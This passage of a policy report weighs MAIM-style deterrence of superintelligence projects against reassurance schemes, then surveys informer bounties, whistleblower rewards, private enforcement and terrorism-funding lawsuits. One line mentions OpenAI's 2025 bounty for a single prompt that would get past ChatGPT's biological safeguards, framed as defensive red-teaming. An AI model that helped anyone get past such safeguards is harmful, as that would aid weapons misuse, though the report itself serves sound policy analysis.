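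Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the critics mistake the defender for the aggressor. In their view, a state that seeks total power is coercing others, and a rival that sabotages the attempt is defending itself. They expect governments to attack threatening AI projects anyway, and think an agreed escalation ladder would be safer than improvised attacks. They also say that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

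An agreed ladder would be safer than none, because a government that suffered a small cyberattack would be less likely to mistake it for the start of a war. It is much less certain that governments would attack anyway. Today they treat training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect those attitudes to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, but if the attitudes don't change, MAIM might create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

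### How long it could last

Large data centres are good targets because the most advanced AI needs so many chips in one place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that this will not last, because algorithms and chips keep improving and developers are learning to spread training across many sites. If a project needs 100,000 chips today and the number falls by two-thirds each year, it will need only about 1,200 in four years, which a government could hide in an ordinary building.

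Sabotage may also become harder. Developers could use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and governments would probably guard their most important projects more closely. If cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left as a threat, and a mistaken strike on a suspected data centre could start a nuclear crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that the threat would restrain the two sides only if both already believed in MAIM. They are unsure whether MAIM would make an accident with uncontrolled AI less likely. It would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but might also encourage governments to build systems that are good at fighting rivals and seeking power.

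Hendrycks and his co-authors never meant the standoff to last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would hold for some years, until governments could move to a system they could verify. They thereby concede most of the objection, and the value of MAIM then depends on what governments do with the time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would use it to pursue international agreements, which they think are worthwhile whether or not deterrence is.

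### Reassurance instead of sabotage

Several proposals from 2026 try to make rivals less afraid, so that they have less reason to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince others that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. Promises are easy to make, and a country that had gained overwhelming power would have little to fear from breaking them. Spending money to show goodwill does not help either, because a government that secretly planned to dominate would spend just as much, since avoiding an early war would be worth even more to it.

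Their more ambitious ideas would make a broken promise costly or impossible to break:

- **Escrow.** The United States would keep a large share of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.
- **Automatic degradation.** If sensors detected an American first strike, a mechanism would lock or destroy important American assets, for instance by cutting the power to military data centres.
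- **Active shields.** Weapons would have built-in limits that prevented their use in a first strike.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic penalties. Any party to the deal could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025.

Patell and Guest acknowledge that if domination were worth 1,000 to the United States, losing chips worth 200 would not deter it, and that AI might make the country so rich that the chips hardly mattered. The United States might also recover the chips by force. An enemy could fake the signal that sets off automatic degradation, or the United States could secretly build new systems without the mechanism. Patell and Guest think the US government is very unlikely to accept such limits now.

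But a rival may not need complete reassurance. Suppose it puts the harm from a preventive war at 100 and the harm from American domination at 1,000. It would be better off attacking if it saw more than a 10 percent chance of domination, so measures that cut its estimate from 15 to 8 percent would be enough to prevent the war. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree greatly about how likely such a war is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who consider it most likely.

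Two of MAIM's critics at RAND have also published alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's AI-enabled weapons by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing countermeasures. Their strategy would not require the United States to slow its own AI progress or anyone else's. It would fail if superintelligence gave one state the complete dominance that Hendrycks and his co-authors fear.

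### Government policy

No government appears to have publicly adopted MAIM or rejected it by name. MAIM's proponents wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the United States must make clear its position on rivals' destabilising projects. American policy has mostly taken a different approach. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it imperative that the United States and its allies win the AI race. A nervous rival could read that as a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence, though it need not be one.

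American security experts now want a deterrence policy to protect AI projects from sabotage. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with leaders from industry, government and civil society. The first item in their table of the most important priorities is a national AI deterrence strategy. Under it, the United States would threaten sanctions, diplomatic penalties or other responses if another state stole American models or attacked American data centres. They found that no government office was yet responsible for producing such a strategy. Baum and colleagues had already proposed in 2022 that threats of retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could help rival AI powers coexist, as described in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

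Deterring attacks on American data centres would conflict with mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), because the better it worked, the less rivals could rely on sabotage to protect themselves from American dominance. The United States could reduce this conflict by threatening severe penalties for theft and for attacks on ordinary AI services, while accepting inspection of its most advanced projects. Gekker and colleagues do not propose this, but they warn that naming AI assets as strategic targets could draw attention to the assets' value and weaknesses.

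### Small groups

MAIM is aimed at states and does not deter a small group that misuses someone else's model, because such a group has no giant data centre to sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept this, so they rely on restricting terrorists' access to AI instead. If MAIM slowed the most advanced projects, it might delay such a group's access to a more dangerous model. It would not affect the models already available, and catching someone who planned to misuse one would still depend on the people around him noticing and being willing to report it.

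## Rewards for people who inform on weapons plots

A bounty raises the chance that somebody around a plotter will inform on him. It also gives plotters a reason to distrust one another, since any of them could collect the money.

Most of the schemes that governments have tried pay for information and leave the authorities to act on it. A reward for capture pays someone to bring in a wanted person, which takes more skill and can encourage violence. Bug bounties pay people to find a flaw before an attacker does. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get past ChatGPT's biological safeguards with one prompt that worked on all ten test questions. Bug bounties are a form of denial because they make misuse harder, but they don't help anyone catch a plotter.

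### Why large plots leak

If each member of a plot has a 2 percent chance of informing, and the members decide independently, a plot of three has a 94 percent chance of staying secret (0.98³), while a plot of 100 has a 13 percent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰). If a bounty doubled each member's chance of informing to 4 percent, the chances of secrecy would fall to 88 percent for the plot of three and about 2 percent for the plot of 100.

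| Members | Chance of secrecy at 2 percent each | Chance of secrecy at 4 percent each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

With the payoffs used earlier (a gain of 10, a loss of 100 and an even chance of punishment after identification), an attacker is deterred if he thinks his chance of being identified is above 20 percent. If informers are the only danger, the bounty doesn't deter the plot of three, whose chance of exposure rises only from 6 to 12 percent. It does deter the plot of ten, whose chance rises from 18 to 34 percent. The plot of 100 was already too risky without a bounty. Bounties therefore threaten large programmes much more than small cells, and someone working alone has no accomplices who could inform on him. But bounties may change the most decisions among medium-sized groups.

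The 2 percent figure is invented, and the true one can be far lower. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, in breach of a treaty that took effect in 1975. If each employee had a 2 percent chance of informing, even 1,000 of them would have had less than one chance in 500 million of keeping the secret. Yet Western governments, though they had suspicions, got their first detailed account from a senior insider only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain.

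Soviet employees couldn't easily leave the country or contact foreigners, and many knew only their own part of the work. Any organiser can limit what members know in the same way. If only 20 members of a 100-person plot know its purpose, and only they can inform, the plot's chance of staying secret rises from 13 to 67 percent.

### Making plotters distrust one another

The arithmetic above treats each member's decision as separate, but a member who suspects that someone else is about to inform has a reason to inform first. Suppose a member values the plot's success at 20 and counts prison as a loss of 100, and the police have promised not to prosecute the first person to inform. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that another member will inform, keeping quiet is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. Informing is worth nothing without a reward, so she keeps quiet, but a reward worth 10 would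 lead her to inform.

Without the reward, a member of the plot would inform on the others only if she put the chance that one of them would talk above about 17 percent. The reward lowers that threshold to 8 percent. Announcing the reward also gives her reason to think betrayal more likely, because the other members can make the same calculation. These figures leave out the danger of revenge, which may matter more to her than the money.

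Economists have tested this mechanism on price-fixing cartels, which also depend on members keeping an illegal secret. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Maria Bigoni and colleagues had pairs of people play rival firms in a laboratory. The players could agree to keep prices high, but they risked a fine if the authorities found out or one of them reported the agreement. In some versions, the first player to report escaped the fine, and in others that player also received a reward.

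Fines alone reduced the number of cartels, but those that formed charged higher prices, partly because players used reports to punish partners who had cheated them. Leniency for the first player to report deterred more cartels, though those that still formed were more stable. When the experimenters added rewards for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level. A second experiment, *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), found that with leniency in place, a high fine deterred cartels even when the authorities had no chance of discovering them without a report. Players seem to have avoided forming cartels mainly because they feared their partners would betray them.

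These results support the idea that a reward can break up a conspiracy before anyone informs. But the players had joined their cartels for money and had no reason to fear one another outside the laboratory. A paid technician in a weapons plot is in a fairly similar position, apart from the danger, but two brothers who share a faith are not. A reward is most likely to work on the members who care least about the cause, so it is less likely to break up a plot made up entirely of believers.

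### Inspection by the people

According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton University workshop, the physicist Leo Szilard suggested in 1946 that citizens could help monitor arms agreements. In the late 1950s Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, and Lewis Bohn independently worked out plans for what Melman called "inspection by the people". Citizens would report violations to an international agency, even those by their own government.

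Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, estimated that a country would need 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate another, and that each took about 400,000 hours of work. A secret force would therefore take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years to build. Inspectors would need to discover only a few parts of the effort, so a small number of informers could expose it. Melman wanted the inspection agency to tell the public what to look for, such as machining to unusually fine tolerances. The agency would also regularly mail itself test letters to detect whether a government was intercepting the mail.

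Melman also commissioned a poll in six countries, asking people whether they would report someone they knew to be secretly making forbidden weapons. The share who said yes ranged from 50 percent in Britain to 83 percent in Japan. Among scientists and engineers, who would be the most useful informers, 84 percent said yes, compared with 69 percent of everyone else. But it is easier to say yes to a pollster than to inform on someone, and many respondents may not have taken "someone" in their country to mean their own government. Melman had no comparable figures for the Soviet Union and thought that inspectors there might get little help from the public.

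The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted rules under which the United Nations would grant informers rewards and asylum, and no country could penalise them. Szilard imagined offices where an informer could arrive with his family, make a statement and receive asylum. In his plan, the accused government would pay the informer $1 million, tax-free, and get the money back if the information proved false. The agency would not have had to pay the reward itself, but a government caught building secret weapons might not pay either.

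The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told a questioner in 1960 that he was ready to sign such a proposal at any time, but nothing came of it. Interest faded later in the decade. Bansak (2012) connects this with the worsening Cold War and the arrival of reconnaissance satellites, which let governments watch one another without relying on each other's citizens.

### Portnoy's four conditions

Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, returned to the idea during the American-Soviet arms talks and set out four conditions for it to work:

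- **Willingness.** Enough people must be prepared to report.
- **A safe channel.** They must have a secure way to reach the authority.
- **Knowledge.** They must learn of the violation and recognise it as one.
- **Verification.** The authority must be able to check what they say.

Portnoy thought willingness to inform would be the hardest to secure. He doubted that anyone could deliver a reward, or protect an informer's right to travel, against a hostile government's wishes. He had more faith in persuading people that the treaty served their country and their own survival. He adopted Melman's test letters as the safe channel, which he thought governments would accept more readily than special telephone offices or a radio transmitter in every home.

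His discussion of knowledge led to the same conclusion as the secrecy arithmetic. Under a treaty that let each side keep more than 1,000 land-based missiles, neither could gain an important advantage without many thousands of people knowing. But under a total ban on nuclear weapons, a few scientists and politicians could break the treaty by assembling three or four bombs small enough to fit in suitcases. The method therefore becomes less reliable as fewer weapons are needed to do serious harm, which makes it less suitable for use against a small group with a pathogen.

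Portnoy also worried about false reports. Honest mistakes could overwhelm the authority, and a cheating government could send in false reports to hide the true ones. A stream of ambiguous reports might also cause one crisis after another until the treaty collapsed.

He proposed three steps to deal with this. The authority would first pass each report to the accused country's main rival, which would compare it with satellite photographs and other intelligence and drop most of the cases. The authority would then confront the accused government with any serious report and ask for documents or, if necessary, an inspection. Sanctions would follow only if the government could neither disprove the charge nor correct the violation. He was encouraged that the European Commission on Human Rights had rejected about 95 percent of some 4,600 applications without involving the governments concerned.

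Repeated checks can filter out most false reports. If an authority gets 1,000 reports, of which five are true, and each check passes 90 percent of the true reports and 5 percent of the false ones, the first check leaves an average of 4.5 true reports and about 50 false ones. A second leaves about four true and 2.5 false. This works only if the second check uses different evidence from the first, since otherwise the same mistakes will get through again.

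The obvious weakness of Portnoy's scheme is that a country's adversary judges the evidence first. The adversary could learn legitimate military secrets from the reports, or demand an inspection in order to spy. Portnoy recognised this and recommended using citizens' reports at first only to supplement other methods. Tips about terrorist plots raise fewer of these problems, because the police can investigate them without another government's permission.

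### Rotblat's version

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project, revived the idea after the Cold War. Rotblat (1993) argued in *Societal Verification* that inspections alone could never be reliable enough for a world without nuclear weapons, where even a few hidden bombs would give their owner great power. He wanted the treaty banning them to require every member to pass a law making it a citizen's right and duty to report violations. Associations of scientists would also watch for warning signs, such as specialists who changed jobs or stopped publishing.

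Rotblat was less keen on paying informers than Szilard had been. He thought that reporting should be a moral duty and that rewards might encourage false reports. To discourage hoaxes, he would have ignored anonymous messages, investigated informers' good faith and perhaps punished deliberate lies. These rules would reduce false reports, but they would also deter honest people who were afraid to give their names. A better arrangement might let informers remain anonymous until investigators had confirmed something they said, and pay them only then.

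Informers can face danger even in a democracy. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant, described its work to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. During the negotiations for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, some experts proposed a "Rotblat clause" to protect people like him, but the governments did not agree to it.

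### The American reward for nuclear smuggling

The *Atomic Weapons and Special Nuclear Materials Rewards Act* (1955) requires the U.S. government to reward anyone whose original information leads it to a nuclear weapon, plutonium or enriched uranium that someone has illegally made in the country or brought into it. Information about an attempt or conspiracy to do either also qualifies, and since 1974 so has information about illegal exports. The Act doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, or a nuclear plot with no connection to the United States.

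The Attorney General decides who gets a reward and how much. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Atomic Weapons and Special Nuclear Materials Rewards Regulations* (1982) require a committee of Justice Department officials to consult the nuclear agencies and normally make a recommendation within 60 days. The amount depends partly on how much material the government recovers, how dangerous it is and how hard the information was to get. The President must approve any reward over $50,000, and no court can review the decision. The government may also let a foreign informer and his immediate family settle in the United States.

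The Act's ceiling is still $500,000. American consumer prices have risen about twelvefold since 1955, so a reward with the same buying power would now be about $6 million. The lack of a minimum is probably a worse problem, because an informer has to take the risk before officials decide whether to pay her $5,000 or $500,000.

No payment under the Act is widely known, but the money comes from intelligence funds, so the government could have kept one secret. The CIA has paid for nuclear information in other ways. The New York Times reported in 2008 that the agency had given as much as $10 million, 20 times the Act's ceiling, to the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers who worked for A.Q. Khan's smuggling network. Their information helped the United States expose Khan's sales to Libya. But a secret payment can't deter other smugglers until they learn of it.

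### Rewards for Justice

The State Department runs a much larger programme, Rewards for Justice, which Congress created in 1984 after attacks on American embassies and Marines in the Middle East. It pays for information that prevents an act of international terrorism against Americans, leads to an arrest or conviction, locates a terrorist leader or disrupts terrorist finances. Rewards initially went up to $500,000 and can now reach $25 million or more. Someone who reported a terrorist plot to bring a nuclear weapon into the United States could therefore receive far more from this programme than under the 1955 Act.

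*Money, Motivation, and Terrorism, Rewards-for-Information Programs* (Ford, 2017) reports that the programme had paid out over $125 million by 2017. The State Department has since put the total at more than $250 million, paid to more than 125 people. A few cases account for much of the money. In 2003 the programme paid $30 million for information that helped American troops find and kill Saddam Hussein's sons, Uday and Qusay.

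The best-known success of the American Rewards for Justice programme is the capture of Ramzi Yousef, who planned the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. Yousef had tried to recruit a student in Pakistan to help him bomb airliners. The student told American officials instead, and Pakistani and American agents arrested Yousef in Islamabad in February 1995. In 1997 Pakistani tribesmen handed over Mir Amal Kansi, who had shot people outside the CIA's headquarters. Both men were fugitives whom investigators had already identified. Scott Stewart, an analyst at the intelligence company Stratfor, noted in 2012 that the programme had seldom prevented an attack. It did so in 1991, when an informer in Bangkok warned American officials of an attack by Iraqi agents, and the government moved him and his family to safety.

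Rewards did much less to find al-Qaeda's leaders. Offers of $25 million did not lead to Osama bin Laden or his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri. Stewart suggested that most people close enough to know where such men were hiding were believers who would not inform for any sum. Others did not trust the United States to protect their families from the group or from the local government. Their fear was reasonable, since Pakistan imprisoned a doctor who had helped the CIA look for bin Laden.

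Bad management made things worse. A congressman who visited Pakistan in 2004 found that the American embassy had effectively shut the programme down and was not advertising the rewards on radio or television, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Hanson on Bounties*. Advertising also has a drawback, because large rewards attract many con artists and disturbed people.

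The same newspaper report called the bounties "a bust". The economist Robin Hanson objected that the government had spent billions on ordinary methods that had also failed to find these men, whereas it paid a bounty only if the information worked. This is a fair defence of rewards, but a large reward can also make a terrorist famous among his followers and put its sponsors and informers in danger. In 1975 the Irish Republican Army murdered Ross McWhirter, a British publisher, three weeks after he offered a reward for information about its bombers.

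It also assumes that informers talked because of the money. Ford pointed out that some act from patriotism or a grudge and might have talked for much less, or for nothing. He found that nobody had evaluated the programme, so its list of successes does not show how many depended on rewards.

The British did better in Malaya, where they fought a communist insurgency from 1948 to 1960. They paid for surrenders as well as captures. Rewards rose with the insurgent's rank and ranged from three to 85 times a typical worker's annual income. In all, 2,702 insurgents surrendered and the British captured 1,287. About 70 percent of those who defected said the rewards had influenced them. In 1950 the British also stopped prosecuting insurgents who surrendered with "blood on their hands". Many soldiers resented this because a murderer who surrendered went free, while a man caught carrying supplies could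 be hanged.

The campaign also cut the insurgents off from food and support, so the rewards were not the only cause of the surrenders. The British controlled most of the country and could protect people who came forward. A RAND study that Ford quotes found that the scheme "got nowhere" until the British could offer this protection. Ford therefore recommended promising informers safety and a place to live as well as money. In the United States, one department can approve the reward while others decide whether the informer gets a visa.

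### Paying company insiders

The largest reward schemes today concern business crime. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Issue Brief* credits the programme with helping to generate over $6 billion in penalties in ten years.

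That figure shows that insiders will talk for money, but not that the programme deters fraud. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, 2022) provides better evidence. It compares firms newly exposed to such rewards with firms that already faced similar ones under state laws. The likelihood of fraud fell by 12 to 22 percent more in the newly exposed firms. This estimate relies on indirect signs of fraud in company accounts, because undetected fraud can't be observed directly.

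The SEC's experience also shows that Portnoy was right to worry about false reports. The commission received nearly 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people.

Congress is considering a similar scheme to combat AI chip smuggling. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) would reward people who report breaches of export controls to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces them. Informers would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines the agency collects (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The agency would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informer every 30 days. The scheme would be a considerable improvement on the 1955 Act because informers would know roughly what to expect.

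The bill has wide support but had not become law by the summer of 2026. A House committee approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 20 May and sent it to the House, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Banks, listed three other chip bills that senators expected to attach to the annual defence bill, but not this one.

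Bounties are well suited to exposing chip smuggling, because moving thousands of chips involves salespeople, shippers, accountants and engineers, most of whom are motivated by money. They may also be the only people who can prove that a company knew it was breaking the rules, and Lawfare reports that the export agency is reluctant to fine a firm without such evidence. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC learned that its chips were reaching Huawei, a Chinese company under American restrictions, only after an outside research firm took apart a Huawei product. By then millions of chips had gone to China. An informer inside the supply chain might have revealed this much earlier.

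The reward is unreliable because it depends on the government collecting a fine. An informer who exposed a company that then paid $20 million would get between $2 million and $6 million, but one who exposed a foreign shell company would get nothing if its owners disappeared with the money. As introduced, the House bill also offered a reward only if the fine collected was more than $1 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, although people who are not American citizens could claim it. Fine-based rewards would not work for most terrorist plots because no fine could be collected from the plotters, so somebody else would have to fund the reward.

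Lawmakers have so far concentrated on protecting whistleblowers at AI companies rather than rewarding them. American senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would forbid companies to retaliate against staff who report dangers or violations, but would not offer a reward. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks, also without paying them. An employee can already claim an SEC award if her company has misled investors, for example about its safety testing. In 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had made staff give up their right to such awards.

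A share of the fines might not persuade many AI researchers to inform. The California law allows penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, so a reward of 10 to 30 percent would come to at most $300,000 per violation. A senior researcher may hold company stock worth millions, and could lose it and her career by informing. Lawmakers could set a fixed reward instead, but they would also have to define what researchers should report. Much of what worries safety researchers, such as a company rushing its tests of a dangerous model, may be legal.

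## Private lawsuits, bounty hunters and hired force

Some schemes pay private people to go beyond reporting an offence and investigate it, bring the case to court, catch the offender or even use force against him. Most of the evidence on how well these schemes work comes from fraud and ordinary crime, because private enforcers need someone to pay them, and mass killers can rarely do so.

### Paying the enforcer the fine

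In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed letting private people and firms do the work of detectives and prosecutors. Whoever caught and convicted an offender would keep the whole fine, and an enforcer who lost in court would pay the defendant's legal costs. Their main worry was bribery. A policeman on a salary gains little from a conviction that costs the offender 10,000, so a bribe of 2,000 to look away leaves both better off. An enforcer who stood to collect the 10,000 would refuse that bribe.

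Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, pointed out that England had no public prosecutors for centuries and relied instead on private enforcers, who received bounties and shares of fines. But they thought that paying enforcers the whole fine would lead to too much enforcement.

Catching offenders is expensive, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Suppose an offence does harm worth 1,000. A government could catch every offender and fine each one 1,000, or catch one in ten and fine each one 10,000. The expected fine is 1,000 either way, but the second policy needs far fewer detectives, so a sensible government sets a high fine and catches few people. Private enforcers who are paid from the fines earn more per offender when the fine is high, so they catch more people.

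Suppose each conviction pays a private enforcer 10,000. Suppose also that the average cost of a conviction is 5,000 when enforcers catch 10 percent of offenders, and rises in proportion to the share they catch. A public agency can stop at 10 percent. Private enforcers will keep joining as long as a conviction pays more than it costs, so they will end up catching 20 percent of offenders, at an average cost of 10,000 per conviction.

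| Enforcer | Fine | Share caught | Expected fine | Enforcement cost per offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency | 10,000 | 10 percent | 1,000 | 500 |
| Private, same fine | 10,000 | 20 percent | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Private, lower fine | 7,070 | 14 percent | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Lowering the fine to about 7,070 returns the expected fine to 1,000, but enforcement still costs twice what the public agency would spend. The government could instead keep the fine at 10,000 and pay the enforcer only 5,000 of it, which would reduce the share caught to 10 percent again. But this revives the bribery problem, since an offender who would lose 10,000 and an enforcer who would gain 5,000 both profit from a bribe of 7,500. Landes and Posner noted that competition limits such deals, because bribing one enforcer does not stop another from bringing the case unless the first has the only evidence.

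Robin Hanson accepts some of this risk in his blog post *Expand Bounty Hunting*, which argues that bounty hunters should replace most government detectives and prosecutors. He would start each bounty low and raise it slowly until the crime is solved, so easy cases would cost little. He expects rival firms to expose one another's crimes for profit, but wants strong competition rules to stop them from colluding to create a police state.

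When the crime is mass killing, too little enforcement is a greater danger than too much. *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines* (Polinsky, 1979) explains why private enforcers could provide too little. An offender cannot pay a fine larger than his wealth, and enforcement good enough to deter almost everyone leaves hardly anyone to fine. Suppose monitoring the trade in dangerous pathogens costs 10 million a year and deters every illegal sale except one, by a seller who can pay only 1 million. A government would gladly spend the money if it prevented attacks that would kill thousands, but a private firm would lose 9 million a year. Private enforcers would need another source of income or somebody richer to sue.

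Landes and Posner also listed ways for an enforcer to cheat. He could invent an offence, frame an innocent person, tempt someone into a crime, or watch a criminal prepare and wait until the crime is committed, because a conviction for an attempt pays less. They expected framing to be less profitable than true accusations, which are usually easier to prove. Even so, in the 1750s a London gang led by Stephen MacDaniel lured young men into robberies and then collected the government's reward for convicting them. For mass killing, waiting is the most dangerous of these tricks, and a government could remove the incentive for it by paying at least as much for stopping a plot as for solving an attack.

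### Bounty hunters

The best evidence that private enforcers can outperform the police comes from American bail. In most states a defendant awaiting trial can pay a bond dealer to guarantee his bail. If the defendant misses court, the dealer typically has 90 to 180 days to bring him back before forfeiting the bail, and may hire a bounty hunter to find him. Many other defendants leave jail on only a promise to return, and the police are responsible for finding those who break it.

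In *The Fugitive*, Helland and Tabarrok (2004) compared these systems using records of felony defendants in large American counties from 1988 to 1996. They matched defendants released on different terms who had similar charges, criminal records, ages and other characteristics. Those with a bond dealer were 7.3 percentage points, or 28 percent, less likely to miss court than those who had only promised to return. Among defendants who missed court, those with a bond dealer were 17 percentage points, or 53 percent, less likely to still be at large a year later.

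Defendants who put up their full bail in cash had their own money at stake, but no bounty hunter would chase them if they fled. They missed court about as rarely as the bond dealers' clients. But 40 percent of those who failed to appear were still missing after a year, compared with 21 percent of the dealers' clients who failed to appear. It seems that the money was enough to make most defendants turn up, but that catching those who fled took someone with a reason to chase them.

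To test whether bond dealers simply choose clients who are easy to find, Helland and Tabarrok looked at people who had been released on a promise to return to court and were then arrested for another crime. Of the 191 released on a promise again, 8 percent became fugitives in the first case, compared with fewer than 2 percent of the 134 who used a bond dealer the second time. Both groups had first been released on the same terms, but judges did not assign the second release at random.

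The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which collected the data, warned in 2010 that the data could not show that one form of release works better than another. They lack information about defendants' jobs, drug use, mental health and ties to the community. Differences in these factors could account for some of the gap in court attendance. They would have to be very large to account for the gap in recapture, since a fugitive's chances of being caught should depend mainly on who is looking for him.

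Little of this advantage would carry over to an unknown attacker. A bounty hunter knows whom he is looking for and has a form listing the defendant's relatives, employers and car. He is also allowed to break into the defendant's home without a warrant. Bail bond dealers often ask a relative to guarantee the bond, so a defendant who owns nothing may still return to save his mother's house. Israel's house demolitions rely on the same concern for family, but a mother who guarantees a bond has consented to the risk. Nobody can ask for such a guarantee from the family of a plotter who hasn't been identified.

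Commercial bail has many opponents, even for ordinary crime. Articles quoted in *Expand Bounty Hunting* report that four states had abolished it by 2008, and that England and Canada treated it as a crime. Critics object that people who have not been convicted must pay a nonrefundable fee, and that bail dealers have a reason to collude with officials to keep bail high.

### Suing on the government's behalf

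The American False Claims Act is closer to what Becker and Stigler had in mind. It lets a private person sue anyone who has cheated the federal government, and the defendant may have to pay up to three times what the government lost. The person who sues keeps 15 to 25 percent of the money if the government joins the case and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't. Unlike a tipster, she can go ahead even if officials are not interested.

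Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, estimated how much fraud these suits prevent in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. For each of four groups of successful cases, the study compares the spending that whistleblowers had called fraudulent with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other spending that had been growing similarly. If the disputed spending then falls below the control, the gap is the estimated saving from the lawsuits.

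The four groups of cases produced $1.9 billion in settlements and, by this estimate, prevented another $18.9 billion of spending in the five years after the first suits. The government's costs were small. It spent less than $108.5 million on all its work on health-related cases in 2018. The estimated saving falls to $5.6 billion if the disputed spending would have stayed level without the lawsuits, and rises to $27.6 billion under another method.

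Nearly all of the saving, $17.5 billion, comes from one group of cases, about hospitals that manipulated their accounts to claim extra payments for unusually expensive patients. Medicare also tightened its formula for those payments in 2003, soon after the first lawsuit, so the suits may not account for all of that saving. The other three groups together prevented about $1.5 billion of spending and produced about $1 billion in settlements. In one of them, over unapproved uses of Botox, spending rose slightly. All four groups were among the largest successful cases, so a typical suit probably prevents less. Even so, the evidence that private suits deter fraud is fairly strong.

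The False Claims Act can apply to some security failures. In 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims that it had sold the government machines with weak cybersecurity, and the former employee who sued received $1.9 million. A laboratory that took federal money while lying about its safety precautions could face a similar suit. But a whistleblower's share depends on money the government has already lost, so she earns nothing for the fraud her suit prevents, even though prevention matters most with a dangerous pathogen.

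### Why victims of terrorism sue the funders

The Anti-Terrorism Act lets Americans injured by international terrorism, and the families of those killed, sue for three times their losses. The attackers are often dead and usually unable to pay damages, so most suits are against people and organisations with money, such as charities, banks and companies that dealt with the group behind the attack.

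Richard Posner, who became a federal judge after writing about private enforcement with Landes, gave the best-known justification for this. In 1996 Hamas gunmen killed David Boim, a 17-year-old American, at a bus stop in the West Bank. His parents sued American organisations they accused of funding Hamas, and a jury awarded $52 million, which the court tripled to $156 million. In 2008 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled that people who knowingly donate to a terrorist group could be liable. Posner wrote that collecting damages from terrorists is almost impossible, so suing their financiers is a better deterrent.

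Posner held that a donor was liable if he knew that Hamas engaged in terrorism or did not care whether it did. This covered donations to Hamas's schools and clinics, because he reasoned that money given for a clinic frees other money for weapons. A donor could be liable even if his donation alone had not caused Boim's death. Posner relied here on old cases in which two fires merge and burn down a house. Courts hold whoever started either fire liable, even though the other would have destroyed the house anyway. He made an exception for doctors and groups such as the Red Cross that treat the wounded on any side.

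Liability on this scale can deter a donor even if the chance of a lawsuit is small. Suppose giving 10,000 to the group is worth 10,000 to someone who has 2 million to lose. A 1 percent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 20,000, so he keeps his money. If giving in secret cuts the chance to 0.1 percent, the expected loss falls to 2,000 and he gives.

The same calculation can lead companies to drop innocent customers. If a bank earns 1,000 a year from a clinic in a war zone and sees a 1 in 10,000 chance of a lawsuit costing 50 million, its expected loss is 5,000, so it will close the account even if it is almost sure the clinic is honest.

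Donors can be judgment-proof too. In 2001, the US government froze the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, the largest charity in the Boim case. Years after the ruling, the family was still trying to collect by suing organisations that it considered successors to the defunct defendants.

### How far liability reaches

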